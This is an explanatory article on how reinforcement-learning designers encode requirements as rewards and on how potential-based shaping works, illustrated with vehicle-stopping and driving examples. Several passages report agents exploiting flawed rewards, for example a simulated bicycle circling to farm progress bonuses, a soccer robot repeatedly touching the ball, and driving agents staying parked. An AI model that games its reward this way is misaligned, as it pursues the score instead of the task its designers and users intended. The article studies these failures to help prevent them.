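# Encoding system requirements through reward shaping in reinforcement learning

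## What does a reward function tell a learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Engineers train robots, vehicle controllers, game players and language models this way. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to show the agent the correct actions, but the designer therefore has to put nearly everything about the task into the reward function.

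Designers usually start with requirements. A machine must not hit anything, must finish by a certain time, and should not throw its passengers about. Turning these requirements into a reward, which is one number per step, is harder than it sounds. Designers also commonly add extra rewards to help the agent learn, a practice called reward shaping.

### A vehicle that has to stop

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 30 m before a line, when a stop signal appears. It must stop within 5 seconds, must not cross the line, and should brake gently. Its controller chooses a new acceleration or deceleration every 0.1 s, so it makes 50 decisions in 5 seconds.

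A vehicle that starts at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. From 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² takes 10/2 = 5 seconds and 100/4 = 25 metres, so the vehicle stops exactly on the deadline, with 5 m to spare.

| Constant braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 6.7 s | 33.3 m | crosses the line |
| 1.8 m/s² | 5.6 s | 27.8 m | stops before the line, but late |
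| 2 m/s² | 5.0 s | 25.0 m | meets both limits, gently |
| 5 m/s² | 2.0 s | 10.0 m | meets both limits, harshly |

The deadline is the tighter of the two limits. Braking at 1.67 m/s² would stop the vehicle right at the line, but only after 6 seconds. The gentlest way to meet the deadline is to brake at 2 m/s² throughout, because losing 10 m/s in 5 s takes an average of 2 m/s², and a controller that brakes more softly at first has to brake harder later. An engineer could program this stop without any learning. That makes it a useful example for thinking about rewards, because anyone can check whether a given reward function leads to the right behaviour.

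### States, actions and the return

Such problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov decision process by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. For the vehicle, a state can be its distance to the line and its speed, so the run begins in (30 m, 10 m/s). An action is a choice of how hard to brake. If the controller brakes at 2 m/s² for one step, the next state is (29.01 m, 9.8 m/s). On a wet road, the next state would depend partly on chance, which is why the model uses probabilities.

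The reward function takes the state, the action and the next state and returns a single real number. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, counting from zero, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. All rewards in the run count equally when γ = 1, and later rewards count for less as γ decreases, until only the next reward matters when γ is close to 0. Because the return varies by chance from run to run, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

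Discounting affects which behaviour the agent learns. Suppose the only reward is 1, given on the step in which the vehicle comes to rest, and γ is 0.99. The gentle stop earns its reward on the 50th step, where it is worth 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. The harsh stop at 5 m/s² earns it on the 20th step, where it is worth about 0.83. The agent will therefore learn to brake hard, even though a quicker stop was not a requirement. In principle γ is part of the problem statement, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people typically choose it to make learning workable, so it is just as much a setting of the algorithm.

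A state has the Markov property if it contains everything from the past that helps predict what happens next. A photograph of the vehicle shows where it is but not how fast it is going, so an earlier photograph would help predict where it will be a second later. Once the state includes both distance and speed, the earlier photograph adds nothing, because two vehicles with the same distance, speed and braking have the same prospects, however they got there. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the traditional assumption about rewards and notes that many real tasks break it, such as completing jobs in order or slowing down for three seconds so that a pedestrian can cross. Deadlines, for instance, fit ordinary rewards badly partly because a state made up of distance and speed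 doesn't include the time.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The most literal reward for the stopping task is 1 when the vehicle comes to rest before the line and 0 on every other step, in a simulator that ends each run after 5 seconds or at the line. This reward is sparse, whereas a dense reward gives useful feedback on most steps, for example through a small penalty proportional to the current speed. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, and that designers often replace it with a dense one because sparse rewards can be hard to learn from.

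An agent learns by comparing outcomes, so if every run ends with a reward of 0, no action looks better than any other. Suppose an untrained controller picks a random value at each step, from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 5 m/s². The random choices largely cancel, and after 5 seconds the vehicle's speed has typically changed by about 2 m/s. It must lose 10 m/s to stop, which happens in fewer than one run in a million. If the controller can only brake, picking at random between 0 and 5 m/s², it brakes at 2.5 m/s² on average and earns the reward in about 99 runs out of 100. The reward function is the same in both cases, so whether a sparse reward is a serious obstacle depends on how often the starting policy happens to succeed.

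Experiments on quite different systems show the same dependence. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, success rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, success went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

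Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never produced a correct answer at the start, so the reward was always zero and so were the training updates. On a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, all four training methods they tried solved the task. On the large graph all four failed, including two that score intermediate steps. Those two methods estimate how much a step raises the chance of eventual success. If no attempt ever succeeds, that estimate is zero everywhere, so even a reward given at every step can contain no information. Adding easier graphs to the training data, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the reward or the algorithm. Adding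 graphs with only two branches did not work, because the model learned to check two branches and then guess.

How bad the slowdown gets, and which part of sparseness causes it, is a question that Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, answer for a simplified mathematical model. Their agent commits to a sequence of velocities and receives most of its reward only if it ends up near a target. Let d be the distance by which the untrained agent misses, measured in units of the target's effective size. When d is large, the time needed to learn grows roughly as

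e^(d²/2) / d²

so that going from d = 4 to d = 5 makes learning more than fifty times slower. Random exploration helps, because it enlarges the effective target. The number of time steps before the reward arrives hardly matters in the model. A late reward only adds a second, fairly short phase, in which the agent already reaches the target and then straightens its path.

The second finding probably does not fully carry over to practice. The model has separate parameters for each time step, and it averages over so many runs that chance no longer affects the updates. With fewer runs, a single number at the end gives little information about which of many actions produced it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, treat late feedback as a real difficulty for drives that last minutes or hours. For a stop of 50 steps, the first finding seems more relevant,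 because the difficulty is in succeeding at all.

Sparse rewards can work if the agent occasionally succeeds. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One scored the direction and size of each move, while the other gave a flat −1 per step, and both gave 100 at the target. Training was slower with the flat penalty, but the agent performed just as well by the end.

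Dense rewards, however, can lead the agent to learn a worse strategy, as the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes for rewards based on distance to a goal. The speed penalty suggested above has this problem. Speed added up over time is distance travelled, so with little or no discounting the agent minimises its total penalty by travelling as short a distance as possible, which means braking as hard as it can. It would quickly learn to stop, but in the wrong way.

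For this reason it pays to keep apart some things that designers often merge:

- The **base reward** states the task, before any shaping.
- A **shaping reward** is an extra reward that the designer adds to the base reward to guide learning.
- The **task metric** is the measure by which people judge the finished behaviour, whatever reward the agent trained on.

Knox and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first two is not always clear in a field like driving, where the designer is not given a "true" objective. Some shaping rewards are built from a potential, a number the designer assigns to each state. These rewards are guaranteed to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, but the speed penalty is not.

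### Scoring a step and judging a run

A requirement is a different kind of object from a reward. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, define it as a function that takes a whole run and returns true or false. Their example is a car on a track, with seven requirements in three classes. Never hitting a wall is a safety requirement, which must hold in every state of the run. Completing a lap in bounded time is the target, which the run must achieve once. The rest, such as smooth steering, are comfort requirements, which the car should satisfy as often as possible, but violating them does not make a run fail. For the stopping vehicle, the line is a safety requirement, the timely stop is the target, and gentle braking is a comfort requirement.

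To compare policies trained on different rewards, Berducci and colleagues use a separate task metric. A run scores 1 if it meets all safety requirements, another ½ if it meets the target, and up to ¼ for comfort, in proportion to the share of comfortable steps. Suppose braking is comfortable up to 3 m/s², and each run ends at the line or after 5 seconds. Then braking at 2 m/s² scores 1.75 and braking at 5 m/s² scores 1.5. Braking at 1.8 m/s² runs out of time and scores 1.25. At 1.5 m/s² the vehicle crosses the line and scores only 0.25, for comfort. The weights rank the target above comfort, and safety above both combined.

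An ordinary reward scores each step without taking the whole run into account. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every step of gentle braking. With γ = 1, braking at 2 m/s² gets a total of 50, and so does braking at 1.8 m/s², which misses the deadline. Braking at 2.5 m/s² stops the vehicle in 4 seconds and meets every requirement, but it gets only 40 because the run is shorter. Booth and colleagues found that experienced practitioners tend to think this way, judging how good each action is in each state, while the algorithm adds the rewards up.

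The mismatch also arises in judging policies rather than single runs. In the notation of Knox and colleagues, R scores one transition, G scores a run, and J scores a policy by averaging G over the runs it produces. This average can hide whether a policy meets a requirement. Suppose the reward is 1 for a timely stop, 0 for running out of time and −10 for crossing the line, again with γ = 1. A policy that crosses the line in one run out of 100 and otherwise stops in time has an expected return of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. A policy that never crosses the line but misses the deadline in 11 runs out of 100 also has an expected return of 0.89. Training on this reward favours neither policy, although only the second meets the requirement never to cross the line.

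## Why is it hard to write requirements as a reward?

To turn requirements into a reward, a designer has to decide what to count, how much each item is worth and whose opinion settles it. More care helps with these decisions, but it does not remove the difficulties that follow from the mathematics of adding up one number per step. The avoidable problems are easiest to see in driving, because Knox and colleagues worked out what the reward functions in 19 papers on the subject encourage.

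### Deciding what to count

The stopping vehicle had only three requirements. For ordinary driving, Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome: progress towards the destination, driving time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the vehicle. A designer has to define each one precisely enough for a computer to calculate it.

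Even progress is hard to express as a reward. The obvious measure, the share of the route covered, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Most people would choose the taxi that cancels. How bad a halfway stop is also depends on why the passenger is travelling. Someone who urgently needs medicine loses more than someone who wants a snack, and the vehicle usually has no information about the reason for the trip.

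Any requirement the designer leaves out of the reward gets a weight of zero. If the reward covers progress but not comfort, the agent will brake harshly whenever doing so saves even a little time. Instructions to a human driver can omit comfort because the driver already knows that passengers dislike being thrown about, but an agent that learns only from the reward has no such background knowledge.

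Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents also have different interests in the same drive, and the right balance may differ between regions or companies. A designer could write a separate reward function for each context, or include the context in the state, but someone still has to set the weights. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers usually train a policy and judge its behavior informally.

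### Putting everything on one scale

The return is a single number, so the designer has to decide how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours spent with the police and the courts, or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. Some outcomes already have a price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. A passenger's fright when the vehicle brakes safely but late is harder to price.

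Adding up the outcomes is a choice, and it lets enough of one outcome make up for another. Suppose a drive succeeds only if the vehicle arrives without crashing. If the reward is 1 point per metre and −100 for a crash, a vehicle that crashes after more than 100 metres has failed but still ends with a positive total.

### Loopholes

Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, so a gap between the reward and the designer's intention tends to show up in behaviour. Suppose the designer of the stopping vehicle gives a reward of 1 each time the vehicle comes to rest, but forgets to end the run there. The vehicle can stop, creep forward and stop again, collecting the reward repeatedly within the 5 seconds. In a well-known version of this loophole, an agent moves in circles to keep collecting the same reward for progress and never reaches its goal.

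*DriveMind* (2025) compares a new method with driving agents whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. The agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ended up with a speed close to zero. A parked car never collides, so its return is 0, the highest possible. A car that drives perfectly also gets 0, so the reward gave the agents no reason to prefer driving, and standing still is much easier to learn.

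That failure is easy to predict and to notice. A subtler one occurred when Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play a racing game with a penalty for distance from the middle of the track. The agent drove competently but kept to the middle, although the fastest line through a bend usually doesn't. To find such loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of each run. If the original run has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault rather than the learning algorithm.

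### Eight checks on 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues first posted their survey of reinforcement learning for driving in April 2021. It covers papers from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on the topic that the team found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. The team reconstructed the reward functions of ten papers in detail. This usually meant writing to the authors, because only one of the ten papers gave its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run in full.

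The survey applies eight checks to reward functions. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault, while the last three are warnings.

| Check | What it looks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than for results, without a guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A clearly worse run that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
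| Risk tolerance | A higher accident rate than people would accept | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, and the mild one in the racing game |
| Missing outcomes | Things that matter but have no effect on the reward | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Redundant outcomes | The same result counted twice | No count |
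| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Gaps in the published problem statement | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards included penalties for changing lanes, leaving the middle of the lane and steering anywhere but straight ahead. These rules of thumb for driving usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Counting shaped rewards involves some judgement, so it may be more telling that none of the eight that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with a separate statement of the base reward or any discussion of whether the shaping was safe.

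All eight teams who described their process started with a weighted sum and then changed the weights or terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. The resulting reward function may suit only the algorithm and length of training that the team used. Booth and colleagues later tested this possibility in experiments with expert designers. Trial and error may also explain why the survey found so few loopholes, because a team whose agent drove in circles would have noticed and changed the reward before publishing.

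### How much is a crash worth?

To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the vehicle stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked vehicle, but only two of the nine reward functions gave it the higher return.

A roundabout controller from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues shows how this happens. At its best speed of 5 m/s, the vehicle earned 5 points every tenth of a second, minus a time penalty of 0.1. A collision subtracted 10 points, which the vehicle could earn back in about 0.2 seconds. On the survey's assumptions, driving 62.5 m and then crashing gives about 600 points, while staying parked until the 50-second limit gives −50. These totals leave out discounting, which most of the papers used, but discounting would not reverse the order, because the crash comes after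 12.5 seconds of large positive rewards, while the parked vehicle receives only penalties.

A reward function can rank those two runs correctly and still tolerate too many accidents. One of the two that passed came from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a controller to cross an intersection. It gave −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Suppose a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and a parked vehicle waits until the run ends after 20 seconds. The returns are then:

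- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Now let p be the probability that an attempted crossing succeeds. Attempting it has an expected return of 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). The indifference point is the value of p at which this equals the return for staying parked:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835

Under this reward function, a vehicle that crashes on slightly fewer than one crossing in six earns more reward than one that stays put. The two earn the same when 16.5% of crossings end in a crash. At that rate, the vehicle completes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, crossings for each crash, and covers another half a crossing before it crashes. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so the vehicle travels 5.56 × 20 m, or roughly 110 m, per collision.

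The strictest of the nine reward functions breaks even at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far per collision, based on police-reported collisions for that age group and a 37-fold increase in risk for alcohol. Holding the intersection controller to even that standard, with everything else unchanged, would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

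The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, a simulator may count every contact, and one of the nine rewards came from the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

A better objection, which Knox and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an untrained agent crashes so often that a realistic crash penalty may teach it not to move. *DriveMind* describes a similar case, where large safety penalties in a reward built around smooth driving led to overly cautious behaviour. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. That seems sensible, but they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn well this way. For now, a low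 penalty may be reasonable for training even if it doesn't accurately reflect what the designer wants.

### Driving rewards since the survey

Later surveys confirm some of these findings without repeating the counts. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed simply add up the reward terms without specifying which takes priority. Nine papers leave out comfort, and none of the reviewed papers adapts its reward to the driving context, such as weather or road type. The only framework they could find for validating a driving reward was Knox's set of checks, some of which they consider impractical to carry out by hand.

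The reward terms have changed little. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and lists collisions, speed and distance from the middle of the lane among the most common terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses separate rewards for distance covered and speed, a penalty for leaving the middle of the lane, and a final reward or penalty when the run ends. The distance and speed rewards largely count the same thing twice, because speed added up over time is distance.

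*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving agents, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. For a collision, it subtracts a randomly chosen weight between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the vehicle's speed. If we ignore its other terms, this reward function ranks a parked vehicle above a crash, unlike most of the reward functions in the Knox survey. But even with the highest weight and a speed of 20 m/s, the collision penalty is only 5, so driving scores higher than staying parked as long as there are more than five successful drives per crash. These rewards are for training in a simulator, and the resulting policy need not be used on a road, but they suggest that low collision penalties were still in use after 2021.

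Designers can also train a model to supply the reward, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a way to cover qualities that are hard to write as fixed rules. This spares the designer some of the work of choosing definitions and weights. But training a model doesn't show whether the reward is right, since checking it against the true objective would require knowing that objective. Most of the eight checks also apply to a learned reward, because they only require calculating the returns of chosen runs.

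### Requirements that no Markov reward can express

The problems so far can arise even when a good reward exists, but for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward works. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for each of three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between rooms A and B, and in each room it either works or recharges. It must work in one room and recharge in the other, but it doesn't matter which is which.

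A Markov reward scores what the robot does in room A without regard to what it does in room B. The return of a policy is therefore a total for room A plus a total for room B. Write V(recharge, work) for the return of recharging in A and working in B. Then

V(recharge, work) + V(work, recharge) = V(recharge, recharge) + V(work, work)

because both sides add up the same four room totals. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards can work, whatever the discount factor.

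Abel and colleagues' proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, deterministic rewards and policies, and an agent that maximises its return from a given starting state. They do not consider whether an agent could learn from the reward in practice.

They also give a method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them in a single action, writes the required differences in return as linear inequalities, and solves for the rewards. The method runs efficiently, but it needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, so a designer who can use it already knows most of what the agent would learn.

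The robot example is not an isolated case. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real requirements are not random sets of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often an engineer will run into the problem.

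### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine three types of task that engineers might want in practice, and require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

The simplest of their results concerns tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward function R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ. If any Markov reward ranks the policies correctly, then a weighted sum does:

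R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

This rules out most other ways of combining objectives. For example, a designer may want to put safety strictly first and consider comfort only to break ties. If the reward gives safety a weight of 1,000, raising the probability of crossing the line by 0.0001 lowers a policy's score by 0.1. The policy still scores higher overall if it gains 0.2 in comfort. A larger weight makes such trades rarer but cannot exclude them, because policies that choose partly at random can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts. A large enough weight would work if the designer only had to rank a finite list of policies.

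Limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the vehicle may cross the line in at most one run in 1,000 and should otherwise brake as gently as possible. Once a policy meets the limit, further safety should not improve its ranking, but a weighted sum continues to reward it. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward gives the right ranking here either, except in special cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit. This restriction seems more serious in practice, because most designers could accept a very large weight on safety, but many requirements are limits.

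A designer may want an agent to avoid gambles. Suppose one policy always has a return of 5, while another has a return of 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. A cautious designer could compare the average square roots of the returns instead, which gives 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all runs in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so no Markov reward has the square root of the original return as its own return. This is roughly because the square root makes the value of a further point depend on how many points the agent already has, and a Markov reward doesn't depend on that total.

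This proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy. It also covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward can exist for only the sequences that can occur, but finding it would take detailed knowledge of the environment, and it might not work in other environments.

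Modal tasks, finally, concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a vehicle may be required to always remain able to stop before the line. If it can brake at up to 5 m/s² on a dry road, it needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. A designer can calculate this distance for every speed and penalise any state in which the vehicle is too close. On a wet road, where the vehicle might manage only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m, so the same reward function does not penalise some states from which it is too late to stop. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a Markov reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in all of them unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

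### Is reward still general enough?

Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They have several replies to these results.

One objection is that expecting a reward to rank every policy correctly is too demanding. A Markov reward can always make one particular policy optimal, provided the policy's choice depends only on the current state and involves no chance. As Skalse and Abate point out, the designer can give 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. For the stopping vehicle, that would mean penalising anything other than braking at 2 m/s². This requires the designer to know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate add that training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. A reward for a requirement probably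 needs to do more than make one policy optimal, but less than rank every policy. It should score policies that meet the requirement above those that fail it, but the order within each group matters less.

Another reply is that the preferences a reward cannot express are unreasonable. According to Skalse and Abate, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show that a Markov reward can represent preferences that satisfy the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and one further axiom, if the discount factor can vary between transitions. One of the classical axioms is that an indifference point always exists, as in the calculation for the intersection. Somebody who puts safety strictly first has no such point, because no chance of arriving could make up for any added risk of a crash. A defender of reward could fairly answer that nobody willing to drive at all has such preferences. This answer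 works less well for a limit on the failure rate, which a regulator or contract may impose whether or not it fits the axioms.

The designer can also change the state. The cleaning robot's requirement has no Markov reward if the state contains only the current room. If the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches between working and recharging. Both acceptable policies then earn the reward at every step after the first, and always working or always recharging earns nothing. The limits that Abel and colleagues prove therefore depend on what the state includes. Adding history to the state gives the agent more states to learn about, and the designer has to know in advance which parts of the history matter.

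## How does reward shaping speed up learning without changing the task?

An agent learns little from a base reward it almost never earns, even if that reward states the task correctly. The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for progress toward the goal, but some early bonuses led agents to collect the bonus and neglect the task. A theorem from 1999 identifies a kind of bonus that does not change the optimal policies. How much faster the agent learns with such a bonus depends on details that the theorem does not cover.

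### The bicycle that went in circles

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained agents to ride a simulated bicycle. Each agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning, how far the handlebars were turned, and how quickly both were changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that agents whose only feedback was a punishment for falling learned to balance after about 500 falls on average.

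Riding to a goal 1 km away was harder because the agent had to balance and navigate at once. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first rewarded the agent whenever it headed for the goal, with no penalty for turning back. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward were 1 point for each metre gained, a lap with a radius of 20 m would earn about 40 points, because the bicycle gets about 40 m closer to the goal before moving away again. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points once, which the circling agent would match after about 25 laps.

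*Examples of AI's behaving badly* lists a similar problem with a soccer robot. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. But a robot can touch the ball repeatedly without playing soccer, just as the bicycle could keep approaching the goal without reaching it. Both bonuses rewarded entering a good situation, with no penalty for leaving it.

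About 20 years later, Le and Chung used newer algorithms to train a single agent that rides the bicycle to the target without any shaping, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). Whether a base reward is too sparse therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a bonus that also charges for going back. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

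F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the base reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property, called policy invariance, holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the task.

A small example shows how potential-based shaping differs from an ordinary bonus. Cells 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row. An agent starts in cell 1 and can move one cell forward or back at each step. Reaching cell 3, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares this base reward with two shaped versions. One adds a bonus of 0.5 for every forward step, and the other uses potentials of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three cells.

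| | Base reward only | With forward bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Step from 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 |
| Step from 2 to 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Return for finishing | 0.9 | 1.85 | 0.4 |
| Return for shuttling between 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.63 | −0.5 |

With the forward bonus, an agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever receives 0.5 on every other step. Its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9²) = 2.63, which is higher than the return from finishing. With the potential, each move back subtracts more than the move forward added. The return from finishing is 0.9 higher than the return from shuttling, the same difference as without shaping.

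The potential also moves the reward to an earlier step. The agent already receives 0.4 for its first move into cell 2, and it loses 0.55 for moving back. Shaping can speed up learning in this way because the agent gets feedback on individual steps before it has ever succeeded.

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards are

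[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. In a run that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so if the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to climbing a hill, where the energy needed to work against gravity depends on the start and end points and not on the path.

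The same argument shows that, from any state s, every policy's expected return falls by exactly Φ(s). In cell 1, where the potential is 0.5, the return from finishing falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the return from shuttling falls from 0 to −0.5. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to algorithms that also reward the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random.

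### Could another kind of bonus be safe?

A bonus for moving forward can leave the best behavior unchanged in a particular task. In the three-cell row, a forward bonus of 0.2 makes finishing worth 1.28 and shuttling back and forth worth 1.05, so the agent still finishes. But if the reward for arriving were 0.5 instead of 1, finishing would be worth only 0.83, and the same bonus would make the agent shuttle.

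Ng and colleagues prove that for every shaping reward without the potential form, there is some environment and base reward for which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. A designer therefore needs the potential form to guarantee that this won't happen, unless they know both how the environment behaves and what the base reward is.

Knowing only some of a task's transitions doesn't help the designer much. Jenner and colleagues show that even when the designer knows some transitions are impossible, for example because a wall separates two cells, the potential form is still the only safe addition, provided the agent has different actions for reaching different next states. For tasks that the designer knows completely, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies. This set of changes is larger, but it differs from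 task to task.

### When a run ends

Most training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish by itself, and the agent can influence it through its choice of final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10, respectively. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent chooses the first goal, even though its original reward is 0.

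Grześ solves this problem by setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends the run. The final step then cancels everything the agent has gained or lost from shaping, apart from the fixed −Φ(s₀). This is why cell 3 has a potential of 0 even though it is the best cell. A state can keep its usual potential in runs that only pass through it. Dropping the shaping reward on the final step would not solve the problem, because the states just before the two goals could have equally misleading potentials.

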